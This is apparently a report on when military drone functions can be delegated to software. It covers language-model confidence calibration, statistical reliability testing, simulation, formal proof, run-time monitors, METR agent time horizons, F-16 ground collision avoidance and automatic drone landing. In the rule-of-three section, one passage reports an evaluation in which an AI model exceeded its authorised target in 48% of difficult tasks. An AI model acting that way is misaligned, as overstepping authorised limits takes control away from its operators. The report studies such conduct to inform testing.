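Handing uncertain cases back to the operator works only if the software tends to report higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, no confidence threshold will help. It matters less whether the software is well calibrated, meaning that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. If a program reports 95% confidence and is right only 85% of the time, testers can discover this and raise the threshold.

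Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have tended to be overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on tasks including science questions, logic puzzles and reading comprehension. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. Like people, they were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. This is a problem if a model's confidence decides which cases go back to a person, because hard cases look safer than they are. In one task, the models guessed how long a person of a given age and sex would live. They were 34% confident that their guess was within a year of the truth, but the true chance was under 10%. Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better on this task overall than the others.

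Calibration varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them impossible to answer without having been in a particular place. Each model's score was the average squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing at random and stating the true chance of being right would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. Five models did worse than random guessing with accurate confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and recent model, scored 0.367. ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but those two models tied at 0.103. The poor results of some newer models are better evidence that calibration does not automatically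 improve as models advance.

A model's stated confidence can also be a reliable guide on one kind of task and not on another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that when six leading models judged the age of an answer's author, the stated confidence of five of them either didn't help predict whether they were right or tended to be higher when they were wrong. An operator would therefore need to test a model's confidence on the function they plan to delegate, since good results on science questions may not carry over.

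A harder test comes from mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving. Across the 87 problems that survived an audit, it gave itself a 62% chance on average. It solved nine, or 10%. Solving nine unsolved problems is a remarkable result, but the forecasts were far too high. They were still useful for ranking. A problem that the model solved had a higher forecast than one it failed on about 71% of the time, and it solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. That would help a mathematician decide where to spend computing time. It would not support delegation without a check, because the model failed on three-quarters of even the favoured group.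 (In mathematics this matters less, as a computer can check the finished proof.)

Training may be part of the cause. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites research in which models trained to imitate examples tended towards calibrated confidence, while training by reward made them overconfident. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, also blame the usual tests, most of which give credit for a lucky guess but not for admitting ignorance. Their own test of factual knowledge, scored from −100 to 100, adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and leaves the score unchanged when a model declines to answer.

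Scores on the test have risen quickly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs it, reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 on a revised version that left out questions that had become too easy (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*). It answered 79% of the questions correctly, which, given its score, implies that it got about 12% wrong.

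Models still differ widely in how they trade coverage against error. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93% of the questions and was right on about 72% of those. It answered more questions correctly than Fable 5 but also guessed more often when it lacked the answer, and the two effects cancelled out in the score. Anthropic, which makes both, reports a similar change between its Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 models. At the other extreme, Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and declined or partly answered the rest. For Fable 5.2, that figure works out at more than half.

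On that evidence, Gemini 4 Carbon is the better candidate for a system that hands back doubtful cases, although Fable 5.2 has the higher overall score. A low rate of wrong answers isn't enough, since a model can achieve it by declining nearly every question. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters had the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Because successive versions differ, a threshold tuned for one model may be wrong for its replacement.

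### Is human performance the right bar?

The route example suggests that a machine need only be about as good as the person it replaces, and can be somewhat worse if it saves enough work. A strong argument for this standard is that delaying software that already makes fewer errors than people leads to errors the service could have avoided. Human crews are far from perfect, as the Predator's accident record showed. Keeping a person involved for safety can also reduce accuracy. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people with an aid more reliable than themselves do better than they would alone but worse than if they relied on it completely.

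One reason to require software to be more reliable than the people it replaces is that copies of a program fail together. Suppose that 100 pilots each independently have a 1% chance of losing a drone on a given day. They lose one a day on average and will almost never lose ten. If all 100 drones instead run the same software, and each day there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it brings them all down, the average loss is the same, but the whole fleet is lost on a single day. An enemy who finds the flaw can also choose when to trigger it. A military might reasonably pay for extra reliability, or run different software on some drones, to reduce that risk.

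The sum uses a single C for person and machine, but their errors may not do equal harm. Colleagues often notice a human mistake in time because they know what such mistakes look like. A machine's mistake may be less familiar, or happen too fast for anyone to intervene. If the machine's errors do twice as much harm on average, it has to make half as many to break even, before counting any effort it saves. The machine's error rate is also an estimate, usually from tests in easier conditions than war, so a sensible buyer leaves a margin.

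"Human performance" is a vague standard. The human baseline in *ConfidenceBench* is one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute for each question. The volunteer scored 0.105, almost level with the two best models, but one person's score doesn't show how well people in general do, let alone trained people with more time. For a military function, the fair comparison is with the crew who would otherwise do the work, using their present equipment and as tired as they usually are. The average score of experts in a quiet room would be too high a standard, and the average score of student volunteers would probably be too low.

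An unreliable function can still be worth delegating when no crew is available to perform it. When a Reaper loses its data link, nobody on the ground can fly it home, and without automatic return it would circle until its fuel ran out. Return software that failed one time in ten would be much worse than a pilot but still well worth having. The same failure rate would be unacceptable when the link was working and a pilot could fly the aircraft home.

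## How much testing does it take to show that a function is reliable?

Testers can easily compare a person's error rate with a machine's once they know both, but they usually have to estimate the machine's rate from a limited number of trials. A function can pass all of those trials and still be too unreliable to delegate. The number of trials needed depends mainly on how rare failures have to be. A few hundred may be enough for a supply-route planner, but software that could bring down an airliner would need more than anyone could carry out.

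### The rule of three

Suppose that a drone's automatic return software has the same chance p of failing each time the data link drops, and that the trials are independent of one another. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value left is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which satisfies:

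(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After ten landings without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 30% (26% by the exact formula). The table shows how quickly the required testing grows.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at ten trials a day |
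|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 3 days |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | about 820 years |

The rule also helps to interpret claims of a perfect score. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 0%. That is a large improvement, but 0% in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and 0% in 1,000 trials with up to 0.3%.

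A function has to be much better than the requirement to be likely to pass such a test. Software that fails on average once in 1,000 uses has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, and software ten times better has a 26% chance of failing at least once. One failure raises the number of trials needed from 3,000 to about 4,700, as long as nobody changes the software in the meantime.

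Many military functions need far less testing than this. The supply-route planner had to be more than 93% reliable when a bad route wasted 1,000 minutes. Testers could show that with 300 routes, even if 12 were bad. Reliability is harder to show when the events are rare. To show that an engine-fault detector misses no more than 5% of faults, testers need it to catch about 60 faults in a row. If one check in 1,000 involves a fault, they would have to wait for about 60,000 checks or create faults on purpose.

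Regulators set the strictest requirement for failures that could destroy an airliner. They want these to be so rare that none is expected in the whole life of an aircraft type, which means about one failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Flying 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years.

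In 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined the ways round this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and found that none worked. One idea was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after testers removed the first bug to 0.08% after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years (by coincidence, the same figure as above).

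Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that at least two versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Showing that failures are independent enough to reach the required reliability would take as much testing as showing that a single program is that reliable.

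Butler and Finelli concluded that people must either accept a lower standard or give up on demonstrating the higher one by experiment. Their argument is arithmetic, so better computers do not change the conclusion for anything that must be tested in real time. They found an exception for slow systems. A program that receives one input a day, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, could be shown to meet the airliner standard in about 1.3 years of testing. Military planning software can receive inputs that rarely, but a computer would have to mark over 400 million plans as good or bad, and for most plans no program exists that can do this.

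According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at the most demanding safety level, but also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

### Why the rule is optimistic

The rule of three works only if the trials are a random sample of future use, so testing 3,000 cases chosen for convenience can't establish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that even this rate is hard to show. Testers need an accurate picture of how people will use the system and must draw their cases from it at random. They must also reproduce the operating conditions faithfully and judge correctly whether each trial succeeded.

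These conditions are harder to meet for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training data instead of rules that a programmer wrote. An engineer who reads ordinary code can often see that two inputs will take the same path through it, so a test of one is evidence about the other. Nobody can yet do this reliably with a neural network. A network that recognises trucks in 3,000 photographs may be relying partly on the roads they were parked on, and so may fail to recognise trucks parked elsewhere.

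Trials also tend to be less independent than the rule assumes. Suppose testers make 3,000 landings, 100 on each of 30 days. Landings on the same day share their wind and light, so failures cluster. If the correlation between the outcomes of two landings on the same day is 0.1, the usual statistical correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. The 3,000 landings then provide about as much information as 275 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90.

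The average failure rate is misleading when an enemy can choose the inputs. If software misreads one image in 1,000 and an enemy learns which kind it misreads, the enemy can choose to supply only that kind. Random trials don't protect against this, however many there are. Testers have to search for failures as an enemy would, and if they find none, that is evidence only about the methods they tried.

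The most practical obstacle is updates, because each new version is strictly a different program with no clean trials behind it. A function that needs 3,000 trials and is updated every month would need 100 trials a day indefinitely. Engineers can reasonably carry over most of the old evidence if an update only changed a menu, but they have a much weaker case for doing so after retraining a neural network, because retraining can change its response to any input.

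### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board found in 2012 that American military testing did not suit systems that choose their own actions. Testers were used to repeating a scripted test, measuring the response and comparing it with a written specification. A drone that finds its own way around a storm may take a different route each time, and several of those routes may be acceptable. The board wanted testers to assess whether the system achieved the mission's goals, and to collect enough data to judge the decisions it made. It also said that testers would need new skills in robotics and artificial intelligence.

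To protect people nearby, test range staff confined each unmanned vehicle to an area based on its scripted path. If the vehicle left the path, even for a sensible detour, they often aborted the test, and in many cases the safety system that ended the flight damaged or destroyed the vehicle. Missile range staff used a more flexible method, calculating the danger to people and property from a model of how the missile flies and fails. The board judged that nobody could model autonomous systems well enough to use this method widely for them.

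The board recommended research on predicting what such systems will do, on creating realistic test environments and on simulation. It also suggested having a person control a stand-in before the machine exists, so that operators can find out what they want from the machine. The board didn't count aborted tests or lost vehicles, so its account is good evidence of what the obstacles were but not of how much they mattered.

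### Simulation

A simulated drone can make a million landings, including some with an engine on fire, without damaging anything. Simulation is better for finding failures than for showing that there are none, because testers can repeat a simulated failure and then check whether it also happens on a real aircraft.

The real failure rate can be as high as the simulated rate plus the share of cases in which simulation and reality give different results. Suppose the software fails on one simulated landing in 100,000, and testers repeat 300 of the simulated landings with a real aircraft and get the same outcome every time. By the rule of three, simulation and reality could still disagree in 1% of cases. The upper bound on the real failure rate is therefore about 1%, the same as the 300 real landings would have given without the simulation.

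Judging each landing only by whether the aircraft crashed gives the most pessimistic estimate of how much testing is needed. Testers can learn much more by comparing height and speed throughout each real landing, and the touchdown point, with the simulator's predictions. Close agreement gives good reason to trust the simulator in similar weather, but little reason to trust its predictions of an enemy's behaviour, which depends on choices that no flight trial can measure.

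### Prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bloomfield and Rushby write that without such knowledge, n hours without a failure give only about a 50% chance of another n hours without one. If engineers have examined the design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, a method called conservative Bayesian inference lets them expect about 10n more hours without a failure after the same n hours.

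The method is conservative because it assumes the worst about the other 5%. Let x be the chance that a faulty system survives the n test hours. After a clean test, the chance of surviving the next 10n hours is:

(0.95 + 0.05·x^11) / (0.95 + 0.05·x)

The least favourable value of x is about 0.78, which gives a 96% chance. But the engineers were already 95% confident before the test, so it added very little. If they were wrong about the design, the calculation is wrong too.

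Bloomfield and Rushby describe how airlines could build up confidence in stages. Few aircraft of a new type fly in the first year, so the maker might need confidence in only 100,000 hours of flight, which 10,000 hours of testing can support. The first year's flights then support confidence in the second year's, and so on. The safety researcher Philip Koopman accepts this where the prior confidence is well founded, but points out that early users take a greater risk. The method also relies on next year resembling this one, which is a problem for a military because even ten years of peacetime flying would provide little evidence of reliability in the first week of a war.

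Bloomfield and Rushby also think that engineers cannot currently reach this sort of prior confidence in a learned system, because they can't examine its inner workings closely enough. If so, conservative Bayesian inference is most useful for the conventional software around such a system.

### Formal proof

A formal proof shows that a program has a stated property for every input within the proof's assumptions, including inputs that no tester thought of. For example, engineers might prove that a drone's return software never commands a height below the safe minimum on its stored map, which no amount of testing could establish.

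Proofs used to be too laborious for most software. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, warned that formal verification would be practical only for systems designed with it in mind. By late 2026, language models were proving properties of existing software libraries, work of a kind that had taken specialists years. A separate program checks every step of each proof, so nobody has to trust the model. Proof is therefore now a realistic option for much more of the conventional code in a drone.

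People still have to check that the proof covers what matters and that its assumptions hold. The height proof doesn't cover a radio mast built after the map was made, and it holds only if the altimeter works. A program that recognises trucks can't be proved fully correct, because nobody can define a truck in terms of pixels. Engineers can prove narrower properties, such as that changing a few pixels in a given image won't change the label, but these don't show that the label was right.

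### Run-time monitors

If engineers cannot prove that a complex program is safe, they can have a simple, well-verified program monitor it. This run-time monitor takes over when the complex program leaves set limits. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system monitors a human pilot in the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby favour this approach for learned systems because the system's safety then depends much less on the learned component, which nobody fully understands.

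A monitor can also greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a learned route-follower leaves its permitted area on one flight in 1,000, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those departures. If the two failures are independent, the drone leaves the area undetected on one flight in a million. Testers can support each of the two figures with a few thousand trials, because they can stage departures for the monitor to catch. Testing the combined system directly would take 3 million flights.

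As with Butler and Finelli's voting programs, this calculation holds only if the failures are independent. If a tenth of the departures happen because of satellite-navigation jamming that also misleads the monitor, the drone escapes about once in 10,000 flights, a hundred times more often than the simple calculation suggests. The monitor therefore needs its own sensors where possible. A monitor that read the same faulty GPS position would not have helped the *Royal Majesty*'s officers.

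A monitor also needs a limit that someone can write down and a safe action to take. It can check whether a route leaves enough fuel, but not whether the route is a good idea. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a train, which can fail safely by stopping. An aircraft can't do that, and a monitor that takes control at the wrong moment may cause an accident, so testers have to count its false alarms as well as its misses.

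### Written assurance arguments

Trials, simulation, proof and monitors produce different kinds of evidence, and no formula combines them all. Engineers in safety-critical industries combine them in an assurance case, a written argument that breaks one main claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence. For the return software, the main claim might be that the drone gets home after at least 999 in 1,000 lost links. The smaller claims would include that the drone detects the loss, determines its position correctly, has a clear route and carries enough fuel. A proof could support the claim about fuel, and flight trials could support the claim about detecting the loss.

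Writing the argument down lets a critic challenge each step, for instance by asking what the drone does if the enemy jams both satellite navigation and the data link. Bloomfield and Rushby want such challenges to be part of the process. But an assurance case adds no evidence of its own, and a long one can look thorough while leaving out an important hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that identifying hazards is not an exact science, and that artificial intelligence may bring new ones.

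### Measuring AI agents

AI agents are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. They can attempt so many kinds of task that a single failure rate would mean little. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead relates an agent's reliability to the length of a task, measured by the time human experts need. METR estimates this time for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. It runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success against the experts' time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

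Horizons shrink quickly as the required reliability rises. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Under METR's formula, the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. Extending the line through those two points to 99% success gives a horizon of about half a minute.

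That last figure is only an extrapolation. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that the line is not straight. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, 30-minute tasks were barely harder than two-minute ones, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range.

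METR's test suite has too few long tasks to measure newer models precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's first estimate of that model's 80% horizon was about one hour. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would barely change how fast they double.

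An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent is consistent. In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, Carchidi (2026) treats reliability as accuracy plus consistency, meaning that the same input should produce the same output. An operator doesn't need a planner to be that consistent, since two different routes could both be good, but the planner should at least succeed repeatedly on the same task. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

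This pattern is much better for delegation than a 50% chance on every task. If the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed third, it will complete about 33% of all tasks in eight out of eight attempts, compared with only 0.4% if every task had a 50% chance. Testers who can tell beforehand which tasks belong to the reliable third can delegate those and keep the others. The pattern also means that six runs of one task give much weaker evidence about new work than runs of six different tasks.

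Performance on real work can be much lower than on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents perform in the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. An operator who knew only the overall rate would trust the agents too little with the checks and too much with the coding.

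*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data of this kind with horizons estimated from benchmarks. For matching models at 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam's numbers imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The comparison is rough, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a different index, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. If 15% were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Even so, a gap this large is a strong reason to test an agent on the work its operators will delegate.

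METR's own tasks are better defined than most jobs, with full instructions and a result that a computer can mark. When people judged the agents' work as a whole, the scores dropped substantially. In November 2026, METR extended its tests to longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Testers of military planning software face the same difficulty with marking. A computer can check whether the forces in a plan would run out of fuel, but experienced officers have to judge whether the plan is any good, and they may disagree.

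## Can operators delegate navigation, landing and collision avoidance?

Testers can judge a landing much more easily than a military plan, because they can see whether the aircraft stops safely on the runway. The results of navigation and collision avoidance are equally clear. The Defense Science Board considered several of these flying functions proven in 2012, and since then they have built the strongest record of any delegated function. In one case, the computer takes control from a pilot who is flying the aircraft.

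### How the F-16 avoids the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. They may lose consciousness in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate too long on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Warnings alone did not solve the problem. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that warning systems are prone to false alarms, that a pilot may respond to a warning wrongly, and that an unconscious pilot cannot respond.

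The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, therefore flies the recovery itself. Thuloweit, in *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes how it works:

1. Software continually predicts the aircraft's path.
2. It compares the path with the heights on a stored map of the terrain.
3. It does nothing until the last moment at which a recovery would still clear the ground.
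4. An autopilot then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
5. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the pilot has control again.

Finding the last moment is mostly a matter of mechanics. If an aircraft dives at speed v and angle γ, and pulls up at n times the force of gravity, the pull uses up a height of roughly:

h ≈ v²(1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1)g)

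An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses about 140 metres of altitude during a 5 g pull-up. If it starts upside down, it also loses 100 metres for each second it spends rolling upright. Engineers know these quantities well for an F-16, and the ground is stationary.

The engineers required the system first to do no harm, second not to impede the pilot, and third to avoid the collision, which is its purpose. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains that the software therefore switches itself off if it can't verify the sensor readings that show which way up the aircraft is, because a wrong reading could make it pull the aircraft into the ground. It also does nothing if it can't confirm that a collision is imminent.

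This order makes sense because ground collisions are rare. Suppose one flight in 100,000 would end in a ground collision. A system that pulled up needlessly on one flight in 1,000 would produce 100 unwanted recoveries for every crash it prevented. Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and they probably would if it interrupted them that often.

To find out how late the system had to act, engineers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed the engineers whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Once past the limit of comfort, a pilot no longer regards an automatic recovery as a nuisance. Lyons and colleagues call the time between that limit and the last possible recovery the "nuisance budget". Earlier projects had set the threshold as a height above the ground. By using time instead, the team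 could describe it with a single equation for all aircraft.

### How well it has worked

Air Combat Command reports that testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the rule of three, that would put the failure rate below about 1 in 560 if the recoveries were independent. The true bound is weaker because testers staged about 16 recoveries per flight. Staged recoveries also provide little evidence about how often the system would interrupt ordinary flying.

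Auto GCAS entered service in 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop it, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both counts are undated, so the present total may be higher. Counting a save takes some guesswork about what would have happened without the system. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a training flight over the American Southwest, and Auto GCAS began the recovery. He woke to hear his instructor shouting "recover" and started pulling up too, so he might have survived without the system.

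The F-16's accident record is better evidence. According to the FAA VAIL Project, which is building open-source versions of the system, F-16s had no accidents of this type in more than eight years after the Air Force installed it.

Even so, the service record is too small to confirm that the system meets its design target, which was that it could have prevented up to 98% of past crashes. If it worked in 12 emergencies out of 12, its failure rate could still be as high as 22%. It would be worth having even at that rate, because the aircraft would otherwise depend on a pilot who is unconscious or disoriented. One Air Force study, cited by Air Combat Command, estimated that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 in aircraft.

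The counts of saves leave out unwanted recoveries and flights on which the pilot had switched the system off. Thuloweit mentions that the test squadron was still testing fixes for problems found in the field, but doesn't say how common those problems were. Some air forces are still waiting for the system. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reports that Taiwan pressed the US Air Force to speed up installation after one of Taiwan's F-16Vs crashed into the sea in January 2026 (*F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」*, 2026). The Americans released software for testing in July.

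### Why pilots came to trust it

Pilots fiercely resisted Auto GCAS during its development, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021). Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots to find out what had changed their minds. The most important reason was that the system gave no false alarms. The pilots had also seen it work repeatedly, and it flew the same manoeuvre they would have flown themselves. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move towards each other as the aircraft approaches the point of recovery, so pilots are rarely surprised when the system activates.

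The study recorded the opinions, not the behavior, of experimental test pilots with unusually long experience of the system. Ordinary pilots may trust it for worse reasons, or trust it too much. A pilot who believes that Auto GCAS will always step in may fly lower and more aggressively than before, and the arrowheads make this easier by showing how much room is left. Lyons and colleagues raise this danger but do not measure it.

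Pilots also wanted final authority over the system. At first, the test team let them override it at any time. The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR quotes Mark Skoog, one of the testers, as saying that a 0.3-second override could make an aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. The team concluded that giving pilots complete authority would reduce protection. Lockheed Martin says that the system in service has an override, so a pilot can still override it by accident.

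### Landing drones automatically

One reason to automate landing is the delay in remote control. A Reaper pilot in Nevada controls the aircraft through a satellite about 36,000 kilometres up, so the picture from the drone arrives at least a quarter of a second late. The pilot takes about half a second to respond, and the command takes another quarter of a second to get back. A gust can therefore push the aircraft for about a second before any correction reaches it. Software on board can respond in a small fraction of that time.

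*Predator B Demonstrates Automatic Takeoff and Landing Capability* (Rees, 2012) reports that the Reaper's maker, General Atomics, had completed 106 automatic landings without a problem by September 2012, two months after the Defense Science Board published its findings. That was good evidence that the aircraft could land itself, but the failure rate could still have been almost 3%. The Air Force did not make its own first automatic Reaper landing until 7 August 2018, according to *USAF completes first auto land using MQ-9 Block 5* (Global Military Communications, 2018).

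Adoption sped up after formal testing ended in October 2020. In July 2021, a test squadron showed that crews could divert a Reaper to an airfield with no specialist landing crew, according to Air Force Reserve Command's *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment*. Bernard's *489th ATKS utilizes new MQ-9 Capability* reports that an attack squadron used the software on a routine training flight that August, a first for its wing. That flight came about nine years after the maker's 106 landings. The Air Force now teaches the method to new crews, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*.

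The Air Force never achieved the 30% saving in Predator operating costs that the Defense Science Board had estimated, because it retired the Predator in March 2018, five months before its first automatic Reaper landing. The estimate also looks high. The board reported that about a third of the staff supporting Air Force drones processed sensor data, and automatic landing would not have changed their work. If staff numbers are a rough guide to cost, automatic landing would have had to cut the remaining costs by about 45% to save 30% overall. The Air Force now values the software mainly because it lets drones use more airfields with fewer people at each, which makes them harder to attack.

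It is harder to say how much safer automatic landing is. Flawless landing software would have saved only about ten of the 65 Predators lost by 2009. Differences between the Army and the Air Force in accidents or training time can't be attributed to the software alone. The Army's drone of the same family landed itself, and the Defense Science Board noted that the Army trained a crew member in three months while the Air Force took ten, but the two services also differed in their missions and in whom they chose as operators. A fair comparison would count accidents per landing for the same aircraft in similar weather.

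### What makes these functions easier to delegate

Landing and avoiding the ground are easier to delegate for four reasons. Success is easy to measure, so testers can score thousands of trials. Engineers have a good physical model, so they can trust a simulation in conditions similar to those in which they have checked it. Sensors detect errors quickly enough for the software to correct them. There is also usually a safe fallback if something goes wrong. The table shows how these advantages weaken in harder functions.

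| Function | Measurable goal | Physical model | Fast feedback | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the ground | Clear the terrain | Good | Yes | Leave the pilot in control |
| Landing | Stop safely on the runway | Good | Yes | Climb and try again |
| Navigating under jamming | Reach the destination | Good | Position may be wrong or missing | Fly home by other means, if available |
| Avoiding other aircraft | Keep a safe distance | Other pilot's intentions uncertain | Yes, if sensors detect the aircraft | Turn away, if the way is clear |
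| Air combat | Survive and defeat the opponent | Opponent adapts | Yes, while sensors work | Withdraw, if the opponent allows it |

The advantages are also specific to the F-16, which has enough thrust to escape most terrain by climbing and so needs only one recovery manoeuvre. FAA VAIL Project explains that slower aircraft, which climb poorly but can turn tightly, need at least three: straight up, climbing left and climbing right. The software must then choose between them. A Reaper would therefore not necessarily match the F-16's record.

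### When satellite navigation fails

Operators can easily delegate following waypoints as long as the aircraft can determine its position. Most drones calculate their position from satellite signals, which are so weak when they reach the aircraft that a transmitter on the ground can drown them out (jamming). An enemy can also imitate the signals to give the aircraft a false position (spoofing). The Defense Science Board listed jamming among the weaknesses that operators should consider. In Ukraine, both sides routinely jam satellite navigation.

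An aircraft can also estimate its position from its own movements, using sensors that measure acceleration and rotation. Nobody can jam these sensors, but their errors accumulate. If the estimate drifts by one kilometre an hour, it could be ten kilometres out after a ten-hour flight, which is accurate enough to find a coastline but not a runway. The aircraft can correct the drift by matching camera images to a stored map, but not over open sea or thick cloud.

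Spoofing is more dangerous for delegation than jamming because the software may not detect it. The software would then steer towards the wrong place, much as the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot did. An aircraft with two independent ways of finding its position can at least detect a disagreement between them.

Losing navigation can disable other mature functions. Auto GCAS looks up the height of the ground at the aircraft's estimated position, so if that position is wrong, it would check the wrong terrain. Under its first requirement, it should switch itself off if it can detect the error. That is the safest response, but it means an enemy might remove a pilot's protection without touching the aircraft. Trials of automatic landing in strong crosswinds provide no evidence about how these functions perform when navigation fails.

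### Flying among other aircraft

Avoiding another aircraft is harder than avoiding a hill because both aircraft are moving and either pilot may turn. If both turn the same way, they can make a collision more likely. DVIDS's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) describes how the developers of Auto GCAS built a similar system for mid-air collisions and combined the two. They had to combine them because a manoeuvre that avoids another aircraft might steer a low-flying fighter into the ground.

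Lockheed Martin presents the combined system as a way to prevent collisions in training exercises and projects that it will save 34 aircraft over 15 years. Collisions are easier to avoid in training because the participating aircraft are known and can carry compatible equipment. A drone in ordinary airspace may meet a glider that transmits nothing, and in war an opponent may deliberately fly straight at the drone. Reliability among cooperating fighters is therefore weak evidence that automated collision avoidance would work in either case.

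### Air combat and uncrewed wingmen

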